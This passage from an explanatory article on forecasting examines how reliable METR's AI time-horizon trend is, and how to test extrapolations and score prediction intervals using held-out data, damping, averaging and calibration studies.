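| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Barry compared the curves by fitting each one with a family of similar tasks left out, then predicting the model's results on that family. A logistic curve with the same β for every AI model predicted best, and it puts the horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours. That is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, but the test covers the whole suite, so a curve can do well on it without being accurate for the longest tasks.

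The drop for private tasks comes almost entirely from five public tasks in machine-learning research. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these five. He thinks the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can move the result. He considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

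Noise in the human times flattens the success curve, just as random errors in recorded inputs flatten a fitted line. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The flatter curve raises the 50% horizon of models near the top of the suite and lowers the 80% horizon of models in general. The longest recorded times are also likely to be too long, because the extremes of any noisy list tend to include the largest errors.

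To correct for this, Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon grew with it, and extended that relationship back to zero noise. This is itself a small logarithmic extrapolation, because it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and extends the line beyond the data, so the result is uncertain. When he added as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the horizon grew by anywhere from 0% to 150%, and he couldn't rule out any correction between zero and 60%.

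Nearly all the reasonable changes lower the estimate, so the true 50% horizon was probably below 12 hours. Even the estimate in the last row of the table is just inside the 95% interval. If the slope stays the same, lowering the starting point from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes delays every later milestone by only 2.3 months on the faster trend, or 4.6 months on the slower one.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

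If the measured task lengths are wrong by the same factor for every model, the trend line shifts but its slope stays the same. When task length doubles every 3.6 months, a tenfold error moves the projected dates by a year, compared with the two years that METR calculated for its original trend.

If the error instead grows with the length of the task, it changes the slope of the trend. Suppose METR's times are correct for one-minute tasks but twice as long as they should be for tasks recorded at 1,000 minutes, and that the error grows steadily in between on a logarithmic scale. If AI models' horizons seem to have grown 1,000-fold, from one minute to 1,000 minutes, they have really grown 500-fold. The measured slope is too steep by a factor of ln(1,000)/ln(500), or 1.11, so a measured doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.0 months. Projected growth over five years drops from 104,000-fold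 to about 33,000-fold.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human times with this distinction in mind. METR treats each time as exactly known and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, and including the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

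Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. We should expect this if the errors mostly affect all models alike. Even if the oldest horizons rose by 28% and the newest by 47%, the gap between them would grow by only a fifth of a doubling.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for harder tasks, though METR has data that could settle this. If it had, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of recent models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

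Two changes that METR made in 2026 show that tilts happen. When it switched to the larger suite, the horizon of the original GPT-4 fell by 35% and that of Opus 4.5 rose by 11%, so the ratio between them rose from 54 to 91. Other models followed the same pattern, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so the long end of the scale relies heavily on estimates.

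The other change was that METR corrected a mistake in March. Its fitting program had penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% point for strong models, whose horizons lie near the top of the suite, by as much as a quarter for recent ones, and tended to lower it for weak models. As a result, progress looked somewhat faster than it was. METR published the doubling times in the table above before making the correction.

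Barry's noise correction would also change the slope of the trend line, because it makes little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. The doubling time is more robust than the horizons, but a correction that applies mainly to the latest models deserves more attention than its size suggests.

### Whether longer tasks are harder in the same way

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from all the models' results and fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty. The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases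 and look the same on METR's chart.

Their two statistical models predicted left-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era AI models, which have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these AI models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the methods give nearly the same success curves.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the method does not force the chart's trend to be a straight line. But they also found that rescaling a measure of ability, without converting it into human time, almost exactly reproduces METR's chart (R² = 0.996). The chart may therefore measure ability more accurately than the length of tasks AI can complete.

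No one has measured the curve that converts ability into time horizon beyond about 30 hours in this suite, so extrapolations past that point depend on its unknown shape. If the curve is flat there, a small gain in ability will bring a huge increase in the time horizon. If it is steep, horizons could stall while ability keeps improving at the same rate as before.

Ajeya Cotra of METR gives a reason to think the curve might flatten. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she argues that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. People can't usefully share the work of debugging a single failing test, but a team can split a month's programming into parts. If all large projects could be divided this way, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough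 might take two months. METR also tries to exclude tasks that split trivially into independent pieces. It would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

The conversion from human time to real work is also uncertain. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code may need much less time. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Real research is messier, and Naam attributes the gap between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal figure to this difference. A constant gap of a factor of 33 would amount to an 18-month delay at a doubling every 3.6 months, but if the gap keeps growing, the trend's slope is also wrong for real work.

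### A forecast that the trend outran

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. Extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 hours because progress might have sped up, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

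METR first published a horizon for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and lowered the estimate to 12 hours in a correction on 3 March. The horizon would now have to double only once in ten months to reach Cotra's median, and even the old trend of doubling every 7 months, starting from 12 hours, would reach 35 hours by the end of December. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours.

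She was persuaded because Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. She did not take the figure of 12 hours literally. Doubling every 131 days from 12 hours would give about 68 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every 89 days would give about 156, so her new guess assumed a pace close to the recent one.

Expectations had been too high a few months earlier. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

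The working week reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range but less than half of her March figure. Six more weeks of growth, with a doubling every 3.6 months, would add only about 30%. The starting point, however, was uncertain enough to cover both outcomes. Extending the interval for Opus 4.6 to the end of December, with a doubling every 131 days, gives a range of 30 to about 380 hours.

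## Tests that show how far a projection can be trusted

Cotra could compare her forecast with new results within weeks, but it may take decades to find out whether a projection across six orders of magnitude was right. Until then, the forecaster has to rely on tests of the existing data, knowledge from other sources, and how well similar forecasts have turned out.

### How far the projection goes beyond the data

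The quickest check is to divide the distance extrapolated by the range observed. In the running example, the tests span four orders of magnitude and the requirement lies 5.8 orders of magnitude beyond the largest test, so this extrapolation ratio is 1.4.

If the tests are evenly spaced, the ratio determines how much the fit magnifies the noise. With five tests, the standard error of the line's height at a ratio of r is

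s·√(0.2 + 1.6·(0.5 + r)²)

where s is the typical scatter about the line. This comes to 0.8 s at the largest test, where r is zero, 2.5 s at the projected requirement and 4.4 s at a ratio of 3.

A high ratio is a warning about noise, but it doesn't show whether the trend will last. Moore used five years of data to forecast eleven years ahead, a ratio of 2.2, and did well. Sevilla and Riedel's median date for breaking RSA-2048 had a ratio of about 2.3, and their target was out of date within five years. The University of Texas at Austin's *Extrapolation Beyond the Range of the Data* gives an example with a ratio of 4, extending the trend in men's best 100-metre times from 2008 and 2009 to 2013. The record fell from 9.69 seconds in 2008 to 9.58 in 2009, so a straight line gives 9.14 seconds for 2013, when the record was still 9.58.

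### Leaving out one point at a time

Next, refit the line with each test left out in turn.

| Test left out | Slope | Input for a score of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1 | 10^9.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 10^9.9 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 10^9.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 10^9.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10^10.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 10^9.3 |

The answers differ by a factor of eight at most, while the limits of the 95% Fieller interval differ by a factor of 22,000. Each refit shares four of its tests with the original, so the lines vary much less than lines through five new tests would, and the eightfold range understates the uncertainty. The jackknife corrects for this by multiplying the standard deviation of the refitted answers by (n − 1)/√n, where n is the number of tests. Here the exponents have a standard deviation of 0.34 and the multiplier is 1.79, which gives a standard error of 0.60, close to the 0.64 from the delta method.

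The test is better at finding a single bad measurement. Suppose someone had recorded the last score as 40 instead of 30. Fitting all five measurements would then give a requirement of 10^7.3. Leaving out any one of the first four would give between 10^6.8 and 10^7.3, but leaving out the last would give 10^9.3, about a hundred times the full estimate. A jump that large is a good reason to repeat the last measurement, though the score could be correct, since the trend may have steepened.

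An error common to all the tests passes unnoticed, because every refit contains it. So does a bend beyond the largest test.

### Holding out the latest points

One way to test extrapolation is to fit the line to the early data and predict the later data. A line fitted to the first three tests predicts a score of 28.5 at an input of 10,000, a hundred times the largest input in the fit. The actual score was 30, so the forecast was good. But the same line predicts that a score of 60 requires an input of 10^11, which is 17 times the input predicted by the line fitted to all the data.

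The line through the first four tests predicts 31.5 for the fifth. It also misses by 1.5 points, but in the other direction, and it puts the requirement at 10^9.3. The two lines forecast the last score equally well, but their estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 53.

A forecaster who wants to predict the input needed to reach a given score should test that prediction as well. Extrapolating from the first three tests gives an input of about 22,000 for a score of 30, but the actual input was 10,000. This twofold error is a more useful warning than a miss of 1.5 points, although it still comes from a much shorter extrapolation than the actual forecast.

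Holding out data can also expose a bad formula if the held-out points are far enough from the rest. A power law through the first three tests predicts 27.5 for the fourth, closer to the actual score of 27 than the straight line's prediction of 24. The fourth test alone would therefore favor the power law, but its prediction for the fifth is 38, eight points too high. Holding out these points can't distinguish the straight line from the S-curve with a ceiling of 50.

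Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, found that short-range performance can mislead. They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes and compared standard statistical methods with TimesFM-3, a Google model pretrained on a huge collection of series. For 12-step forecasts, TimesFM-3's average error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method for the same process and series length. But when they ran three such pretrained models to 48 steps on growth that had levelled off, all three forecast a decline over the second half, while the true level stayed flat.

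A held-out point is a fair test only if no one has used it to choose the formula. If a forecaster tries ten formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the last score, that score is part of the fit. Ebrahim and colleagues guarded against this by fixing their main methods, measures and five hypotheses before making any forecasts, and none of the hypotheses held without qualification.

The result of a single held-out test may be luck. With a longer record, the forecaster can repeat the test from many starting dates, as Farmer and Lafond did with their hindcasts of technology costs. Five data points allow only a few such forecasts, and none of them comes close to covering six orders of magnitude.

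### Checks against outside knowledge

One test is whether the line eventually gives impossible values. If the score in the running example is the percentage of questions answered correctly, it must lie between 0 and 100, but the fitted line passes 100 at an input of about 10^17.6 and is negative for inputs below 0.01. The line must therefore fail somewhere in both directions, and the forecaster needs a reason to think that it holds as far as 60. Similarly, the line through the two sprint records reaches a time of zero for 100 metres in about 2096.

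The input is also limited, for example by world output, which is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year. At $1 per unit of input, the estimated requirement in the running example would cost $5.8 billion, which a large company could afford. At $1,000 per unit, it would cost $5.8 trillion, about 5% of a year's world output, and the upper end of the Fieller interval would cost around 30 times a year's world output. Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing image-recognition error to 1% would cost 10^20 dollars, which is about a million years of world output.

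A compute projection can also be checked against the energy it would require. The Direct Approach, with the refitted scaling law and an ideal judge, put the training compute at 10^39.8 operations. Recent AI chips perform on the order of a trillion operations per joule, so this would take about 6 × 10^27 joules, roughly ten million times the world's annual energy use. Chips would have to be millions of times more efficient to make such a training run feasible.

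A calculation that gives an impossible requirement may still be right, in which case no one will reach the goal by that method. A forecaster should not cut an interval off at the largest affordable budget, because the money available doesn't affect how much input the task needs. A ceiling on the result is different because it restricts the shape of the curve. World output is still useful for deciding how much precision to aim for. Both 10^17 and 10^25 dollars are far above it, so it makes no practical difference which figure is correct.

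It also helps to convert the requirement into years and check how often similar trends have kept their slope for that long. If the largest affordable test doubles in size every year, going from 10,000 to 5.8 billion takes about 19 years. The check should include trends that failed, such as the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped.

### Scoring an interval

Once outcomes are known, the simplest test of a forecaster's intervals is their coverage, the share that contain the outcome. If 95% intervals contain only 80 of 100 outcomes, they are too narrow. But coverage alone is easy to manipulate. Someone who gives absurdly wide intervals 95 times out of 100 and very narrow ones the other five times will have about 95% coverage but no useful forecasts.

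The interval score, also called the Winkler score, penalises width as well as misses. Let the interval run from l to u, let x be the outcome, and let α be the probability that the interval should miss (0.05 for a 95% interval). The score is

(u − l) + (2/α)·(l − x) if x is below l

(u − l) if x is inside the interval

(u − l) + (2/α)·(x − u) if x is above u

Lower scores are better. For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so missing by one unit costs as much as 40 units of width.

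Because of the factor 2/α, a forecaster who wants a low average score should report the limits they believe. Raising the upper limit slightly widens the interval, which adds the amount of the increase to the score, but it also reduces the penalty by 2/α times that amount if the outcome is above the new limit. These two effects cancel on average when the probability of an outcome above the limit is α/2, which is 2.5% for a 95% interval.

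When a forecast is of a requirement, we can score its exponent, so that one unit is one order of magnitude. Suppose someone eventually reaches a score of 60 in the running example and learns how much that required. The table scores three intervals as if the forecaster had given each as a 95% interval.

| Interval for the exponent | Score if the answer is 10^10 | Score if the answer is 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
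| Fieller, 8.1 to 12.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Delta method, 7.7 to 11.8 | 4.1 | about 12 |
| Leave-one-out range, 9.3 to 10.2 | 0.9 | about 73 |

The narrowest interval scores best if the answer is 10^10, so one outcome can't show which method is best. Over many forecasts, a few misses like the one in the last column would outweigh a long run of lucky hits. Scoring the inputs themselves would make the upper limit of 3.1 trillion dominate the Fieller score, and an error at the lower end would hardly count.

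An interval with no upper limit gets an infinite score even when it accurately describes what the data can rule out. Forecasters who produce such intervals can instead score their forecasts of the result at a chosen input, because the intervals for those forecasts always have finite limits.

Coverage is best reported alongside the score. Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested 68% intervals on about 150 years of economic data. For variables that fluctuate around a stable average, such as growth rates, their simplest model treated each year as independent. Its ten-year intervals typically contained only 50% of outcomes. The intervals from a model in which each year partly depends on the last contained 70%, but were typically about 40% wider, and the two models had nearly the same interval scores. The organisers of a large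 forecasting contest ranked entries by a scaled interval score and also published how far each entry's coverage was from 95%, according to their page, MOFC's *M4 competition*.

### Why intervals are usually too narrow

That contest was the fourth of the M competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis started around 1980. The organisers release the early part of many time series, mostly from business and economics, and compare each method's forecasts with the later part.

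*Confidence Intervals* (Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues, 1987) examined the 1,001 series of the first competition. About as many of the observations used to fit the models fell outside the intervals as theory predicted, but far more of the later observations did, for the great majority of series, methods and forecast horizons. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of methods that gives recent values more weight, contained between 71% and 87% of later values. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (2023) found that both standard methods and its own produced intervals that were too narrow on the 3,003 series of the third competition.

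Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: random errors, the estimates of the model's parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process will continue as before. Most intervals for time series account for only the first. The regression intervals for the running example account for the first two.

The fourth competition had a more encouraging result. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that the two most accurate methods also specified their 95% intervals remarkably well. But both methods used machine learning to learn from many of the competition's 100,000 series at once, which a forecaster with one short series can't do. Even for yearly series, the competition required forecasts only six years ahead.

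Lunsford and West tested longer horizons using 136 series for ten economic variables in up to 18 countries. They fitted each model to at least 48 years of data, then forecast the average value over the next 10, 25 or 50 years. For each kind of variable, the table gives the typical coverage of 68% intervals from a model that suited it, with the range for the middle half of the cases in brackets.

| Years ahead | Variables with a stable average | Variables that drift, such as interest rates |
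|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% (61% to 80%) | 70% (58% to 77%) |
| 25 | 66% (53% to 78%) | 72% (39% to 84%) |
| 50 | 54% (28% to 80%) | 78% (44% to 89%) |

Lunsford and West considered none of their six models well calibrated at 50 years. For the shortest fits, a 50-year horizon is an extrapolation ratio of about 1, lower than in the running example. The evidence at this horizon is thin because each series contained only two non-overlapping 50-year periods. Lunsford and West chose 68% intervals partly because checking a 95% interval requires enough data to see rare outcomes.

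*Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) also found that coverage fell as the forecast horizon grew. In one set of forecasts, the coverage of a method's 90% intervals fell from 85% at the shortest horizon to 76% at the longest. In another set, it fell from 41% to 14%.

More data helps with some of these problems. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations, the 80% intervals from standard methods were too narrow with 24 observations, but with 96 or more they contained at least 80% of outcomes on average. Coverage varied widely, though. When the level of a series had jumped, the standard methods treated the jump as noise, and their intervals became so wide that they contained at least 97% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's coverage averaged close to 80% but ranged from 58% to 92%, depending on the process and the length of the series.

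Averaging over different forecast distances can mislead in the same way. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five pretrained forecasting models and found them better calibrated than two older methods, although both accuracy and calibration got worse further ahead. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 such models and found widespread miscalibration. One model's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. Pooling all forecast distances, as Adler's team had done, hid part of the problem. The calibration error was 40% larger when measured at each distance separately and then averaged, because intervals too wide at one distance no longer offset intervals too narrow at another.

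### Damping the trend

One remedy is to let the slope fade with distance. A damped trend multiplies the slope by a factor φ, slightly below 1, at each step beyond the data. In the running example, let a step be one order of magnitude. At h orders of magnitude beyond the largest test, the forecast is

30.6 + 5.1·(φ + φ² + … + φ^h)

where 30.6 is the height of the fitted line at the largest test.

| φ | Score at 100,000 | Score at 10 million | Highest possible score | Input for a score of 60 |
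|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damping) | 35.7 | 45.9 | no limit | 10^9.8 |
| 0.95 | 35.4 | 44.4 | 127.5 | 10^11.0 |
| 0.9 | 35.2 | 43.0 | 76.5 | 10^13.7 |
| 0.8 | 34.7 | 40.6 | 51.0 | never reached |

The forecasts for the next test differ by at most one point, which is less than the noise. But the requirement for reaching the target is almost four orders of magnitude higher with φ at 0.9 than without damping, and with φ below about 0.85 the target can't be reached. Damping is a cautious choice for forecasting the next few results, but a distant inverse projection depends mainly on φ, which can't be estimated from five tests.

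The competitions provide some support for damping at short range. The fourth competition's benchmark averaged three kinds of exponential smoothing, one of them with a damped trend. *The M4 Competition* reports that none of the six entries based purely on machine learning beat this benchmark, although the result doesn't isolate the effect of damping. Having a damped trend available also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. In Ebrahim and colleagues' simulations of growth that levels off, a program that could choose between damped and undamped trends still had 2.1 times the error of the best method with 48 observations.

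Assuming a slowdown can also make forecasts too low, as it did for the International Energy Agency's solar forecasts.

### Averaging several formulas

Averaging the forecasts of several methods has a better record. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, list this among the findings that have held up over time. In their comparison, a simple average of two standard methods was almost as accurate, by one measure, as the far more complex method that came second in the fourth competition. Twelve of the 17 most accurate methods in that competition were combinations.

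The absolute error of an average forecast is never larger than the average absolute error of the individual forecasts, and it is smaller whenever some of them are too high and others too low. But it can be larger than the error of the best method. Ebrahim and colleagues expected an average of three standard methods to beat each of them, but one method did better alone. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which method will be best may still prefer the average.

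The estimated input needed to reach a distant score depends on how the forecaster combines the fitted curves. The straight line reaches a score of 60 at an input of 10^9.8 and the power law at 10^6.2, but the S-curve has a ceiling of 50 and never reaches it, so the three requirements have no meaningful mean. Averaging the three predicted scores at each input gives a curve that reaches 60 at about 10^7.6, because the power law rises fast enough to dominate the average. Taking the median score instead gives 10^9.8, because the straight line is the middle curve at that distance. These two reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 150.

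Averaging the limits of the intervals is worse, because it hides the disagreement between the two formulas. The Fieller interval is 10^8.1 to 10^12.5 for the straight line and 10^5.0 to 10^9.0 for the power law. Averaging the exponents gives 10^6.6 to 10^10.7, which is no wider than the straight line's interval. A forecaster who is unsure which formula is right should mix the two probability distributions, which produces an interval covering most of both.

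*Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) presents intervals that remain valid for an averaged forecast even if every model in the average is wrong. But for time series, the guarantee holds only with large amounts of data and only if the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time. A forecaster extrapolating a new trend from a few points can't count on either condition.

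### Widening intervals by past errors

A forecaster can make hindcasts and set the width of new intervals from their errors rather than from the residuals. These errors include the effects of noise, poor estimates and wrong formulas, so the forecaster doesn't have to separate them.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* tested a related correction. It used each model's early forecasts to measure how often outcomes fell below each predicted percentile, then relabelled the percentiles to match. In one example, 90% intervals that had contained 77% of later outcomes contained 91% after the correction. Across all models, the pooled calibration error fell by 37%. But the average error at each separate distance fell by only 19%, and the part of the error that pooling hides grew by 24%.

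The correction had this weakness because it was the same at every distance. Suppose 80% intervals contain 95% of outcomes one step ahead and 65% ten steps ahead. If both distances are equally common, pooled coverage is 80%, so the correction changes nothing and the ten-step intervals stay too narrow. Collecting errors separately for each distance fixes this but takes more data.

The errors used for the correction also have to come from the past. When the researchers drew the forecasts at random from the whole record, the pooled error fell by 67% instead of 37%. The lower figure is the realistic one, because a forecaster can't use errors that haven't happened yet.

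Intervals with good average coverage can still have poor coverage in some periods. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for intervals based on past errors, reports that 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage over a full test, but coverage over the latest 100 intervals varied considerably. One method gave the narrowest intervals at the shortest forecast distance and the widest at the longest, so forecasters should compare methods at the distance they need to forecast.

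In the running example, fitting the line to the first three tests gives two forecast errors, of 3 and 1.5 points, and fitting it to the first four gives one more. These three errors are far fewer than the 19 needed for a 95% conformal interval, and none comes from a forecast more than two orders of magnitude beyond the data. To use past errors for a longer projection, the forecaster must assume how they grow with distance, as in Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs, and can test that assumption only over the distances in the record.

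### Adjusting the forecast by judgment

A fitted line reflects only the data, and a forecaster often knows more. The developers may have announced a new design, a supplier may have closed, or the people who ran the fourth test may remember that the equipment was faulty. Ignoring such information to stay objective would make the forecast worse. Choosing a formula, a starting date or a damping factor also requires judgment, and an explicit adjustment at least lets others see what it changed.

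Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos cite work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who compared experts' forecasts with those of well-informed laypeople and with simple extrapolations of current trends. Most of the experts were no more accurate, and they found it harder to change their minds when new evidence arrived. Makridakis and his colleagues also argue that people greatly underestimate uncertainty, partly because believing they can predict the future relieves their anxiety about it.

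Tetlock's comparison is stronger evidence against replacing a trend line with an expert's opinion than against correcting it for a specific known fact. Judged by the roughly 40 hours reported in November, Cotra's January forecast of AI time horizons adjusted the old trend in the right direction but by too little, and her March guess went too far.

Forecasters can test whether their adjustments help by recording the unadjusted forecast, the adjusted forecast and the reason for the change before the outcome is known, then scoring the intervals of both forecasts afterwards. An adjustment that narrows an interval needs a particularly good reason, since most intervals are already too narrow.
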